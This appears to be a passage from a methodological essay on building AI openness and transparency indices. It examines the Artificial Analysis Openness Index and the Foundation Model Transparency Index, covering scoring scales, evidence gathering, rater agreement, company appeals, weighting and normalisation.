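A compiler can write one question with several levels instead of a series of yes/no questions. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Specification V1.0* sets out the levels for each of the index's six components. Tokens, in the first row, are the word fragments that a model produces. Some companies hide the tokens a model produces when it reasons before answering.

| Component | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
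|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: access | No API | API that hides some tokens | API that shows all tokens | Public download |
| Weights: licence | Closed weights, or no commercial use | Commercial use, with attribution | Commercial use without attribution, perhaps with other limits | No meaningful limits |
| Data: access | Little or nothing | Partial details of the sources | Full details of the mix, plus a substantial part of the data | All the data |
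| Data: licence | No commercial use, or no substantial data | Commercial use, with attribution | Commercial use without attribution | No meaningful limits |
| Method: disclosure | Little or nothing | Architecture | Some further technical details | All key technical details |
| Method: code and its licence | No code | Names of the software frameworks, which are open to commercial use | Full training code or a guide | The same, with commercial use allowed |

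The specification rates two models on nearly every scale, so we can check their published scores. OLMo 3 gets 3 points on every component except its data licence, which requires attribution and earns 1. Its total is 16 of 18 points, or 89 out of 100. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 gets 3 + 2 for its weights, 2 + 1 for its data and 3 + 1 for its method, for a total of 12 points, or 67 out of 100.

Some levels combine several conditions, so scorers have to choose the level that fits best. For pre-training data, the 2-point level requires full details of the mix and the release of more than a trillion tokens. Taken literally, the rule gives 1 point to a developer that provides full details and releases 900 billion tokens, the same score as one that describes its sources and releases no data. It is unclear how to score a developer that releases two trillion tokens but discloses nothing about the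 rest.

Even the order of the levels is open to dispute. A licence for weights that requires only attribution gets 1 point, while a licence that doesn't require attribution but has other limits gets 2. Many users would rather credit the developer than accept a ban on certain uses.

Adding the levels up requires more than a correct order. On what the OECD calls an ordinal scale, such as restaurant ratings, a higher number means more of something, but not how much more. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences between the numbers represent equal differences in the thing itself. If $m$ is the number that a scorer assigns and $t$ is the true amount, an interval scale satisfies

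$$t = a\,m + b, \qquad a > 0$$

whereas an ordinal scale requires only that $t$ is higher whenever $m$ is higher. We can therefore replace the numbers on an ordinal scale with any others in the same order without losing information. But the replacement can change which of two sums is larger.

Suppose that outsiders can use model C only through an API that shows all tokens, and that its developer has published some further technical details about its method. C gets 2 points for access to the weights and 2 for disclosure, for a total of 4. Anyone can download model D, but only for research, and its developer has disclosed nothing else. D gets 3 points, so C ranks higher. If the four levels of access stay in the same order but are given the values 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 3, C gets 2.5 points and D still gets 3, so D ranks higher. The order of the levels is therefore not enough to determine which model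 is more open.

With values of 0, 1, 2 and 3, an API that shows all tokens counts as two thirds of the access that a download provides, although nobody outside the company can obtain the weights. That may be about right for a firm that wants to build a chatbot, but it is badly wrong for a hospital that isn't allowed to send patient records to an outside server, or for a researcher who wants to study the weights themselves. Summing the scores also treats steps on different components as equal. Moving from such an API to a public download earns one point, and so does describing the architecture of a model whose developer had previously disclosed nothing about its method.

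The licence component makes up for some of this. A developer that moves from an API to a fully permissive release gains 1 point for access and 3 for the licence. But a developer that releases the weights only for research gains just 1 point out of 18, however useful the weights are to researchers.

Artificial Analysis could choose values to suit a stated audience, or split each scale into yes/no questions. Yes/no questions would make the assumption about spacing easier to see but wouldn't remove it, because adding up the answers treats every yes as worth the same. As long as the company publishes the component scores, readers who dislike the spacing can substitute their own.

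### Questions that do not apply and facts that others hold

Some questions have no answer for some companies. The EU's template for training summaries, for example, has a field for an authorised representative, which only some providers need. Blankvoort and colleagues have four questions about this field, worth 3 points each, and most of them begin with "if required". Suppose a provider doesn't need a representative and earns 66 of the 88 points available on some other set of questions. There are three ways to handle the remaining 12 points:

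| Treatment of the 12 points | Calculation | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as lost | 66 / 100 | 66% | C+ |
| Award them | 78 / 100 | 78% | B |
| Leave them out | 66 / 88 | 75% | B |

The first treatment is unfair to the provider. Leaving the points out is the most natural choice for a single document, but it suits a ranking less well, for the reasons discussed with the FMTI. Awarding the points keeps the questions the same for everyone, but it gives providers points for having nothing to report.

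Follow-up questions cause a similar problem. One of the 242 questions, worth 3 points, is about whether the summary links to its earlier versions. Three more, worth 5 points together, are about how those versions are numbered and whether readers can open the links. If scorers mark the follow-up questions as failed whenever the links are missing, that one omission lowers the score by 8 points instead of 3.

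Another problem is that a supplier or customer may hold the information a developer is asked to disclose. Under a rule the FMTI relaxed in 2025, the developer gets the point if it names the other party. The rule generally also covers contracts that forbid disclosure, provided the developer is clear about the obligation. AI21 Labs, which trained its model on other companies' hardware, got no point for energy use. It wrote that its suppliers had sustainability programmes, but under the rule it apparently needed only to say that it lacked the figure and name the supplier that had it.

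A good argument for this rule is that a company cannot disclose what it doesn't know, and a reader who learns the supplier's name at least knows whom to ask. But under the rule, a full score on usage data can mean that a company has explained what it doesn't know. Writer satisfies all five indicators on usage data, yet Wan and colleagues report that no company provides detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. Writer and IBM disclose that they lack key information from the businesses that run their models. The exception for contracts is harder to justify, because a company can choose to sign a confidentiality clause and still get the point.

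Artificial Analysis treats missing information the opposite way. If a developer builds on someone else's model, that model's restrictive licence or limited disclosure can lower the new model's score, even if the developer is not at fault. For an update, Artificial Analysis counts only what the developer discloses about the new release, though the developer may declare which parts are unchanged. This rule is probably why GLM-4.5 gets 3 points for method disclosure while its successor, GLM-4.6, gets 1.

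Both policies make sense given what each index rates. The FMTI rates companies, so it is reasonable to check whether each company has disclosed what it can. Artificial Analysis rates models, and someone who wants to retrain a model needs the data, no matter who is withholding them. In either case it would help to record whether each point was awarded because the fact is public, because someone else holds it, or because there was nothing to disclose. Readers could then count only the public facts.

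### Letting users choose the indicators

The FMTI team wrote its 2025 indicators between January and March 2025, and outside researchers and an advisory board then reviewed them. The team also used conversations with companies to set, among other things, the limit of five data sources and the rule on suppliers. The scored companies thus had some influence on how strict the index would be. The OECD recommends involving both experts and stakeholders at this stage, but the stakeholders could equally be the people who use AI systems.

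Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, ran six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals with a panel that initially had 31 members, including 11 health professionals, four software developers, six patients, caregivers or parents, and three medical students. The first workshop used open questions and no prepared framework, so that panel members could raise their own concerns before hearing the experts' categories. Of the 29 people who filled in the questionnaire, 13 had never come across the idea of AI transparency, though 25 rated it important or very important.

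For the second workshop, the researchers drew up 26 candidate indicators from a Swiss e-government standard, the EU's AI Act and the FMTI, and kept 18. Each participant sorted the indicator cards into three groups, "essential", "useful but not essential" and "accessory", and briefly argued for their choice after each card. They had to judge relevance without considering feasibility. This follows the OECD's advice to start from what is desirable, but someone still has to check afterwards whether outsiders can observe the answers.

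The ability to request human review of an automated decision ranked first, with 84 per cent calling it essential. Explaining the factors behind a decision, documenting the training data and stating the model's confidence each got 68 per cent, while the indicators on environmental impact got 4 per cent. The FMTI, by contrast, has separate indicators for energy, carbon emissions and water.

The result reflects what people in a hospital want to know, but a compiler can't simply adopt a panel's list. The panel's top choice, a right to human review, is a safeguard that a company could grant without disclosing anything about its model. Under a strict definition of transparency, the compiler would have to narrow it to a question such as whether the hospital tells patients how to request a review.

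Card-sorting can also miss important indicators, because participants can only rank the cards they are given. Bjelogrlic and colleagues later added two indicators, on the confidentiality of data and on patients' information and consent, and confidentiality became a top priority in the scenarios where AI was more involved in care. The researchers recommend that others reuse their procedure but not their percentages, because the participants were volunteers at a single hospital. A panel of copyright holders or software developers would almost certainly have sorted the cards differently.

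## Gathering the evidence and scoring it reliably

Raters can apply even a clear scoring rule only to the evidence they have. For an AI index, that evidence can come from the raters' own search of public documents, company-written reports, or an AI agent that searches for the raters. The FMTI team has tried all three, so its data show how much the choice matters.

For the first edition, in 2023, the team searched for all the evidence itself. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* required a developer to state a fact in its documentation or explicitly point readers to it. Developers lost the point if they were too vague or didn't link to a key document. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), the team's first write-up of the 2024 edition, lists four weaknesses of this method. Researchers could overlook documents scattered across the internet.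 The information they found often related only indirectly to the indicator, which left more to their judgement. Searching also gave companies no chance to disclose anything new, and it took a lot of work.

The team therefore switched to company-written reports in 2024, assuming that a company knows its own model best and has a strong incentive to present it well. In a footnote, Bommasani and colleagues also wondered whether a fact counts as transparent if a systematic, high-effort search fails to find it.

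The share of contacted companies that agreed to write reports then fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent (7 of 23) in 2025, according to the website of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Wan and colleagues researched six others, including Anthropic and xAI, that they considered too significant to leave out. The remaining ten got no score. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined. One company told the team that it did not see itself as an AI developer, another that its staff were too busy, and a third that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers sell to businesses.

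xAI and Microsoft both refused to write a report, but xAI was scored anyway and tied for the lowest score, while Microsoft received no score. An index that relies on companies to volunteer reports should state in advance which companies the raters will score even if they refuse.

### Why company-written reports score higher

The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six others averaged 25. The medians are 41 and 22, so the gap isn't only due to IBM. Wan and colleagues offer two explanations. A company that writes a report can disclose facts that no search could have found because they weren't public. Companies that decline to write one may also be less transparent in general.

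The first explanation fits the pattern across domains, because upstream facts such as energy use or the organisation of staff are the least likely to be public already. Companies that did not write reports earned about a quarter as many upstream points as those that did, and a little over half as many points in the other two domains. (Wan and colleagues describe these figures as shares of the indicators satisfied, but that would put the group's average well above 25, so they must be ratios between the two groups' scores.)

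Better evidence comes from the switch to company-written reports between 2023 and 2024. The team scored the same model from each of three companies on the same indicators both times. AI21 Labs rose from 25 to 75, Meta from 54 to 60, and OpenAI from 48 to 49. Six months had passed, so the reports may not account for all of the change. Still, it seems that writing a report can raise a company's score by 50 points or by almost nothing, depending on what the company is willing to include.

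Wan and colleagues tested the second explanation by comparing the two groups on six indicators that a company can satisfy only by making something public, such as its weights or terms of use. Writing a report should not help much with these, because the team could have found the evidence without one. The companies that wrote reports still did better, averaging 4.6 points compared with 3.5 for the others.

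As a rough estimate, if the same ratio held across all 100 indicators, the second group would have averaged about 41 instead of 25, so lower general transparency would explain about 13 of the 29 points between the groups. But all 13 companies satisfied two of the six indicators, the change log and the terms of use. On the other four, the groups averaged 2.6 and 1.5, and that ratio would explain about 23 of the 29 points. Both explanations are probably partly right, but six indicators are too few to tell how much each contributes. Wan and colleagues treat all 13 companies the same way, so a company's rank depends partly on whether it took part.

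### What an AI agent adds to a search

For the six companies that did not write reports, Wan and colleagues also used an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4. For each indicator, the agent received the definition, the detailed criteria and an example of a good disclosure. It could run up to ten web searches, limited to the company's sites and its pages on platforms such as Hugging Face, and could extract text from PDF files. It returned its evidence, a list of what was missing and a proposed score. The team used the evidence but set all the scores itself.

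Team members then compared the agent's findings with their own. The table gives the average number of indicators per company on which one side found more relevant information than the other.

| Domain | Team found more | Agent found more |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Model | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Downstream | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| All | 8.0 | 13.0 |

The agent did best on downstream indicators, where the evidence tends to be scattered across many pages. Wan and colleagues think it did worse on upstream indicators because the facts there are usually in a few long documents that require careful reading. The results suggest using both methods, since each missed a substantial amount that the other found.

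The team and the agent also made different kinds of mistakes. The team mostly missed relevant information (false negatives). The agent did this too, but it also retrieved material that looked relevant but did not bear on the indicator (false positives). Wan and colleagues found that telling such material from relevant evidence often took deep expertise, so a team that accepted an agent's findings unchecked would probably award points that companies had not earned. Much stronger models have come out since Claude 4, and a new comparison might well favour the agent more.

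Because Anthropic was one of the six companies, using its model created a possible conflict of interest. The counts show no sign of favouritism. For Anthropic, the agent found more than the team on 13 indicators, exactly the average, and the team found more than the agent on 9, close to the average of 8.

### How often two scorers agree

Once the reports were ready, two team members independently scored each company on each indicator. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4 per cent of 1,300 decisions and disagreed on 138. That sounds high, but two people who scored at random would also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

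$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If both scorers award points at the same rate $p$, they both award a point by chance with probability $p^2$ and both withhold it with probability $(1-p)^2$, so

$$p_e = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Wan and colleagues do not report a kappa for 2025, but we can estimate it. With $p = 0.41$, the average share of points in the final scores, chance agreement is about 0.52 and kappa is 0.78. But the scorers worked before the companies' responses raised the scores, so $p$ should be lower. If it was as low as 0.31, kappa is 0.75. The same method gives 0.68 for the 2023 edition, close to the 0.67 in the original preprint, which describes that level as substantial agreement.

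This calculation overstates kappa because it assumes a single rate of awarding points for all companies. Scorers who know that IBM discloses nearly everything and xAI very little can agree by chance more often than the formula allows for. If we calculate chance agreement separately for each company from its final score, kappa falls to about 0.72.

Figures from the earlier editions suggest that clearer rules improve agreement between scorers more than a different source of evidence does. Bommasani and colleagues had expected company reports to make scoring less subjective, but they report that agreement barely changed, from 85.2 to 85.3 per cent, when reports replaced searches in 2024. It rose to 89.4 per cent in 2025, after the team had rewritten most indicators and added examples of good answers. The companies also changed, so the editions aren't strictly comparable.

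### How much noise is in a total

The disagreement rate also gives an idea of how far scoring mistakes could move a company's total. Suppose that every indicator has a correct score and that each scorer gets it wrong with probability $e$, independently of the other scorer and of the other indicators. The two disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

$$2e(1-e) = 0.106, \qquad e \approx 0.056$$

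Each scorer would then be wrong about 5.6 per cent of the time. The standard deviation of one scorer's total over 100 indicators would be

$$\sqrt{100 \, e(1-e)} \approx 2.3 \text{ points}$$

About 95 per cent of totals would fall within 4.5 points of their expected value. The standard deviation of the difference between two companies' totals is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single total, or about 3.3 points, so the two-point gap between Google and Amazon could easily be noise.

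Equal error rates would also pull scores towards the middle, because a company with few points has more zeros that a scorer could wrongly mark as ones. On average, a company that deserved 14 would get 18, and one that deserved 95 would get 90.

These figures describe a single scorer, before the two discuss their disagreements and settle on a score. If discussion always produced the right answer, only errors made by both scorers would remain, about 0.3 per cent of decisions, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If discussion were no better than tossing a coin, the error rate would stay at 5.6 per cent. The noise after discussion is therefore probably between 0.6 and 2.3 points, and nearer the lower figure if most disagreements arise because one scorer overlooked something. According to the 2023 preprint, disagreements generally came from such oversights or from different readings of the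 scoring rule.

All this assumes that errors are independent, but many are not. If the search missed a document, both scorers will give a zero and agree. They will also agree if they misread the rule in the same way, which is quite likely when both belong to the team that wrote it. Agreement therefore shows only that the scorers treated the evidence consistently, which they can do even when it is incomplete.

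BLOOMZ seems to be an example of a missed fact. In 2023 it got a zero on whether the developer discloses who owns the hardware used for training. The EleutherAI critics say this information is in the BLOOMZ paper, which the model's documentation links to at the start. They make a similar complaint about the training data, saying the model card links directly to its documentation. Under the FMTI's rule, a clear link to the information should have been enough. If both scorers overlooked the link, the mistake would have raised the agreement rate. The critics' rescoring gives BLOOMZ 85 per cent, but that figure also reflects disputes about what the questions mean. For example, at least seven points depend on whether its licence counts as a usage policy.

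The critics suggested publishing error bars based on the scorers' disagreements. These would show readers that small gaps between scores mean little, but they would not capture mistakes the scorers shared. To find those mistakes, someone outside the team needs to repeat both the search for evidence and the scoring for a sample of indicators.

### Do appeals correct errors or reward effort?

The companies being scored are the most motivated outside checkers. In every edition, the FMTI team has sent them their initial scores and let them object. In 2023, companies had two weeks to respond and could cite only information that was already public on 15 September. Eight of the ten companies contested scores. They contested an average of 8.75 scores each and gained an average of 1.25 points, so about one objection in seven succeeded. Hugging Face was among the eight, but BLOOMZ's zero for hardware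 ownership did not change.

From 2024 on, companies could also disclose new information at this stage, and the exchanges became much longer. In 2025, companies had a week for a first response, and many followed up with emails and video meetings. On average, they clarified, corrected or otherwise updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. The 9.71 average can't cover all 13 companies, because no whole number of points divided by 13 gives that figure, but it fits 68 points divided among seven companies. If these were the seven that wrote their own reports, this stage accounts for about a third of the gap between them and the other six.

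Scoring errors can explain only a small part of the 9.71-point increase. A single scorer with an error rate of 5.6 per cent would take about three points from a company that deserved 54, and the loss would probably be smaller once the two scorers had talked. Even if the company got all three points back, more than six would remain unexplained. The gain in 2023, when only existing public information counted, was also much smaller. Most of the increase probably came from companies disclosing more or describing more precisely what they had already disclosed. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that companies' effort considerably influences their scores.

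Rewarding that effort is reasonable if the aim is to get information published, because Stanford CRFM (2025), the research centre that runs the index, provides all 13 final reports on its website. But rewarding it makes the totals harder to compare. AI21 Labs scored 66 after gaining 19 points at this stage. Without them it would have scored 47, about the same as Anthropic. A company with more staff to spare can also answer more questions, even if it isn't writing answers for the score.

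A more basic flaw of appeals as a check on errors is that companies have no reason to contest points they did not deserve. A company that responds can recover points it was wrongly denied and keep those it was wrongly given, while both kinds of error remain in the score of a company that stays silent. To balance this, raters could recheck a random sample of the points they awarded. They could also publish each company's score before and after the appeal, so that readers can see how much of the total came from it. In 2023, the EleutherAI critics similarly proposed that the team publish the score changes, the arguments for them, and the name of whoever approved each one.

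### Language and conflicts of interest

The evidence found also depends on who does the searching. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that information about companies outside the United States may have been harder to find with English queries on Google, which may partly explain why those companies scored lower on downstream indicators. For Alibaba and DeepSeek, a Chinese-speaking team member did an extra round of searching and annotated the relevant documents.

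The comparison with the agent suggests that Alibaba was still hard to research. The team found more than the agent on 16 indicators, twice the average, and the agent found more than the team on another 16. Language may not fully explain this, since the agent found more than the team on 17 indicators for Mistral, and DeepSeek's numbers were close to average. Both scorers may also have relied on the same person's reading of a Chinese document, in which case their agreement would be little evidence that the reading was right. A second Chinese speaker would have made the check more independent.

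The raters also have ties to some of the companies they rate. Wan and colleagues disclose these in detail:

- Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025. The paper states that the team had finalised all scores by then, that Klyman had no further part in the project, and that Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed Klyman's contributions.
- Shayne Longpre had been an intern at Google in 2022 and 2024, and Sayash Kapoor worked at Meta until December 2020.
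- Percy Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, which the index does not score, and did postdoctoral work at Google in 2011 and 2012.
- The Stanford centre and its parent institute have partnerships with Google and IBM.

IBM's 95 points are the highest score in the index's history, so the partnership with IBM will attract attention. Wan and colleagues say that these institutional ties did not affect the scoring, and nothing in the published data suggests otherwise. IBM's report is public, so a sceptical reader can check each of its answers against the rule. Low scores are harder to check, because the reader would have to search for facts that the team may have missed. A team can reduce the problem by giving each company at least one scorer who has no ties to it, though this won't help when the ties are with the whole institution.

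## Setting the weights

Once the raters have scored every indicator, they have to decide how much each one counts. The OECD points out that giving every indicator one point is still a choice of weights, and that a dimension with more indicators then counts for more. On the FMTI, the downstream domain makes up 36 per cent of the total, the upstream domain 34 and the model domain 30, only because of how many questions the team wrote about each.

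The differences are larger within the domains. Wan and colleagues use 12 indicators for how a company acquired its training data but only three for accountability, which covers internal oversight, whistleblowers and commitments to governments. Data acquisition therefore counts four times as much as accountability. This is probably because companies can acquire data in many ways, and public, crawled, licensed, user, human-made and synthetic data each have at least one indicator.

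The result also depends on the level at which the compilers apply equal weights. Greco, Ishizaka and colleagues (2018), in *On the Methodological Framework of Composite Indices*, mention an Italian dataset with 134 indicators in 12 dimensions of different sizes. An index built on it can weight the indicators equally or the dimensions equally, but not both. To weight its three domains equally, the FMTI would have to give 0.98 points for each upstream indicator, 1.11 for each model indicator and 0.93 for each downstream one. Wan and colleagues also publish a plain average of each company's percentages on the 15 largest themes, leaving out the other four. Anthropic scores 52 on this measure instead of 46, partly because data acquisition, where it satisfied only 3 of the 12 indicators, counts for under 7 per cent of the score instead of 12 per cent.

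### What releasing a model is worth

In their 2023 critique, the EleutherAI writers argued that the FMTI gave far too little credit for release. By their count, 3 of the index's 100 points covered the two most fundamental questions about a model, with one point for whether outsiders can get its weights and two for whether they can get its training data. The FMTI team replied that a developer who releases a model's weights scores on six indicators, including the change log and the policy on retiring old versions. The critics found that GPT-4, a closed model, had earned five of those six points.

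The two sides were counting different things. An open developer can expect to earn all six points but would lose only one by keeping its model closed, so the critics' count better measures how much the index rewards release. The 2025 edition gives no greater reward for release. It has one indicator for open weights, one for whether a third party has direct access to the data, and one for whether the developer describes the data well enough for others to replicate it.

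Whether 3 points is too few depends on what the index is for. If access matters because it lets outsiders check a developer's other claims, it should count for much more. A small share is easier to defend in an index of what companies tell the public about themselves. The compilers should choose that share deliberately, but here it seems to result from how many questions they wrote on other topics.

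In Artificial Analysis's rubric, 6 of the 18 points, or a third of the score, are for access to a model's weights and the licence on them. The three licence components together carry 9 points, or half the score. This overstates the importance of legal terms a little, since only the last of the 3 points for code depends on permission for commercial use. Counting only that point for code leaves 7 of 18, or 39 per cent.

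A developer that changes the licence on its model's weights from research-only to fully permissive gains 3 points, as does one that publishes all its training data for the first time but forbids commercial use. A company that wants to build a product would much prefer the new licence, while a researcher would probably prefer the data. The rubric also averages the scores for pre-training and post-training data, so a developer that releases all of its post-training data but none of its much larger pre-training data gets half marks for access to data.

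### Ways to choose the weights

Greco and colleagues find that equal weights are the most common choice and list the usual reasons for them: they are simple, the compilers lack the theory or evidence to justify other weights, the people involved can't agree, or equal weights seem objective. They quote Chowdhury and Squire, who call equal weights "obviously convenient, but also universally considered to be wrong". An index that gives one point for publishing the training data and one for publishing a contact address treats the two as equally important, which hardly anyone believes. Still, equal weights are a reasonable default when nobody can defend a specific alternative, because readers can at least see what the compilers did.

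Compilers can also ask experts to set the weights through a budget allocation, in which each expert divides 100 points among the indicators and the compilers average the answers. Suppose a researcher gives 40 points to access to a model's weights, 50 to training data and 10 to documentation, while a business customer gives 60, 10 and 30. The averages are 50, 30 and 20, a set of weights that neither of them chose. The OECD recommends the method for at most 10 to 12 indicators because experts find longer lists too difficult. It could work for the six components of the Artificial Analysis index or the three domains of the FMTI, but not for 100 separate indicators.

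Experts' answers also depend on how the compilers ask. Greco and colleagues describe a test in which 20 experts weighted the eight indicators of the Technology Achievement Index, a country index, once by budget allocation and once by the analytic hierarchy process, in which experts compare indicators in pairs. In most cases, the same expert's answers disagreed between the two methods.

A survey can reach many more people. *MusGO* (Batlle-Roca, Ibáñez-Martínez et al., 2025) adapts an earlier framework by Liesenfeld and Dingemanse to music-generating AI models. The researchers asked 110 people linked to music information research to rate how relevant each of 11 categories was to openness, from 1 to 5. Source code, training data and model weights had a median of 5, and the others had medians of 3 or 4. The researchers then revised the list to eight "essential" categories, which make up the score,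 and five "desirable" ones, which only break ties. They gave the top three double weight, so each counts for 2/11 of the score and each of the other five essential categories counts for 1/11.

The survey supports the order of these weights better than their size. A median of 5 instead of 4 doesn't imply that a category matters twice as much. Licensing counts towards the score but datasheets, which document a model's data, don't, even though both had a median of 4 and slightly more respondents agreed with the proposed criterion for datasheets. The survey didn't include the essential category on evaluation, which the researchers added in response to comments. Batlle-Roca and colleagues say they use the score only to order the models and don't mean to reduce openness to one number, so these choices matter less.

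Survey weights also depend on who answers. Batlle-Roca and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents were mostly male academics in Europe and North America. *MusGU+* (2026), which proposes an evaluation centred on musicians, argues that models can look similar on MusGO even when musicians would find one much easier to use than another. In a news post also titled *MusGO*, Kalra and Dingemanse (2025) of the European Open Source AI Index say they are exploring whether openness criteria should have different weights in different fields. That seems sensible, since much training music is copyrighted and its owners often won't let developers publish it.

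Another approach is to derive the weights from the data. Principal components analysis finds the weighted sum that varies most across the units being scored. Suppose three indicators have equal variances, two of them have a correlation of 0.7, and the third is uncorrelated with both. The first principal component gives equal weights to the two correlated indicators and a weight of zero to the third, however important it is. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, note that such weights don't reflect the value judgements behind an index and are hard to explain. The Product Market Regulation Index used the method before switching to a simpler one. Principal components analysis would be a particularly bad choice for a formative index such as the FMTI, whose indicators need not correlate.

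The "benefit of the doubt" method gives each unit the weights that make it look best. In symbols,

$$B_c = \max_{w \ge 0} \frac{\sum_q w_q I_{q,c}}{\max_k \sum_q w_q I_{q,k}}$$

so that a unit gets 1 if, under some set of weights, no other unit beats it. In the example from the start, public download, training data and documentation gave model A scores of 1, 0 and 0.33, and model B scores of 0, 0.6 and 1. With all the weight on the download, A gets 1, and with all the weight on documentation, B gets 1. They tie, and neither developer can complain that the compilers picked weights to suit its rival. But the method has hidden A's failure to publish any data, and because each unit has its own weights, the scores are hard to compare.

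*The Use of Information Entropy and Expert Opinion* proposes a compromise in which experts set a minimum and maximum weight for each indicator, and an algorithm picks the weights within those limits that best separate the units. The limits rule out absurd weights, but an indicator that separates companies well isn't necessarily important. For an openness or transparency index, it is probably better to choose the weights for a stated audience and explain them.

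### How normalisation changes influence

Even with the weights settled, the choice of a common scale can change how much each indicator matters. Two common formulas are min-max, on the left, and the z-score, on the right:

$$I_{q,c} = \frac{x_{q,c} - \min_k x_{q,k}}{\max_k x_{q,k} - \min_k x_{q,k}} \qquad\qquad I_{q,c} = \frac{x_{q,c} - \bar{x}_q}{s_q}$$

Here $x_{q,c}$ is the raw value of indicator $q$ for unit $c$, and $\bar{x}_q$ and $s_q$ are the indicator's mean and standard deviation. Min-max sets the lowest observed value to 0 and the highest to 1. A z-score is the number of standard deviations a unit is above or below the mean. Compilers can also replace the values with ranks, or use fixed goalposts, which are end points chosen in advance, such as 0 and 100 per cent.

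The table shows the results of all four methods for three invented models. The two indicators always have equal weights, and ranks run from 1 (worst) to 3 (best).

| Model | Training data published | Tests outsiders can repeat | Fixed goalposts | Min-max | z-scores | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0% | 80% | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.06 | 2.0 |
| F | 20% | 50% | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 2.5 |
| G | 10% | 0% | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.66 | 1.5 |

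E ranks first with fixed goalposts, but F ranks first with every other method. The models differ by at most 20 percentage points on training data and by up to 80 on tests. Fixed goalposts preserve this difference in spread, so the tests have more influence. Min-max rescales both indicators to run from 0 to 1, so F's 20 per cent on training data becomes a score of 1.

Min-max can also make a comparison between two models depend on another model. Suppose a fourth model comes out whose developer has published all its training data and made 10 per cent of its tests repeatable. F's score for data then falls from 1 to 0.2 and its total to 0.41, while E stays at 0.50 and overtakes it. Z-scores have a similar problem, because a new model changes the mean and the standard deviation. Ranks are not sensitive to extreme values, but they ignore the size of the differences. E would rank just as high on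 tests with 51 per cent repeatable as with 80.

Fixed goalposts suit most openness indicators, because "nothing released" and "everything released" are natural end points. Both the FMTI and the Artificial Analysis index in effect use them, since their rules define in advance what earns no points and full marks. Converting the FMTI's indicators to z-scores would give rare disclosures extra influence. Only IBM satisfies the indicator on licensed data sources, while five companies satisfy the one on open weights, so the gap between passing and failing would be 1.8 times as large for licensed data as for open weights.

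### Nominal and effective weight

An indicator's effective weight is its influence on the differences between final scores, which can be far from its nominal weight. Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a university dean who wants publications, teaching and administrative work to count equally, and so gives each a weight of one third. If the three are uncorrelated but publication scores have seven times the variance of each of the others, the final score mostly reflects publications, with a squared correlation of 0.78 for publications and 0.11 for each of the other two.

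The dean could fix this by standardising the three scores. But if teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, the squared correlations become 0.23 for publications and 0.66 for each of the other two. A good teacher tends to score well on administration too and so gains on two scores, while a strong publication record raises only one.

Paruolo and colleagues propose to measure influence with the correlation ratio, which the statistician Karl Pearson introduced in 1905:

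$$\eta_q^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\left(\mathrm{E}[S \mid I_q]\right)}{\operatorname{Var}(S)}$$

The numerator is the variance of the average total score across the values of indicator $q$, and the denominator is the variance of the total scores. The ratio is 0 if the average total is the same at every value of the indicator, and 1 if the indicator determines the total. It also equals the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the indicator were constant. If the relationship is linear, the ratio equals the squared correlation, but it also captures curved relationships.

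For a yes/no indicator, the calculation is easy. On the 2025 FMTI, the five companies with open weights average 50.0 points and the other eight average 34.9, while the overall mean is 40.7. The variance between the two groups is

$$\frac{5 \times (50.0 - 40.7)^2 + 8 \times (34.9 - 40.7)^2}{13} \approx 54$$

The variance of all 13 totals is 535, so the correlation ratio for open weights is about 0.10. Only IBM and Writer disclose the energy use of their final training run. They average 83.5 points and the others 32.9, which gives a ratio of 0.62. Both indicators have a nominal weight of 1 per cent, but energy disclosure is far more strongly related to where a company ranks.

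Disclosing its energy use would still earn a company only one point, the same as releasing its model's weights, so it wouldn't necessarily move the company up the ranking. The nominal weight is the number of points a disclosure earns, while the correlation ratio measures how closely that disclosure is associated with the overall score. Both are relevant to the EleutherAI criticism, because in 2023 releasing weights earned very few points directly but went together with much higher upstream scores.

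Nominal and effective weights often differ widely in established indices. In the 2009 Human Development Index, income per head had a weight of 33 per cent and school enrolment 11 per cent, but Paruolo and colleagues found correlation ratios of 0.84 and 0.81. They call the weights "little more than cosmetic" because the four indicators correlated so strongly. *Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) applies the same measure to three more indices, including the Resource Governance Index, which rates the transparency and accountability of the oil, gas and mining sectors in 58 countries. The table shows some of both papers' findings, with each influence given as a share of the sum of that index's correlation ratios.

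| Index | Component | Nominal weight | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource Governance Index | Reporting practices | 40% | 30% |
| Resource Governance Index | Safeguards and quality controls | 20% | 28% |
| Times Higher Education ranking, 2008 | Ratio of teachers to students | 20% | 9% |
| Good Country Index | Culture | 14% | 24% |
| Good Country Index | International peace and security | 14% | 2% |
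| Water Retention Index | Slope of the land | 20% | 31% |
| Water Retention Index | Percolation to groundwater | 20% | 10% |

In the Resource Governance Index, reporting practices were meant to count twice as much as safeguards, but the two had almost the same influence on the result. In the Good Country Index, peace and security correlates negatively with the other six components, so it has almost no influence despite its equal weight.

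### The effective weights of the FMTI's domains

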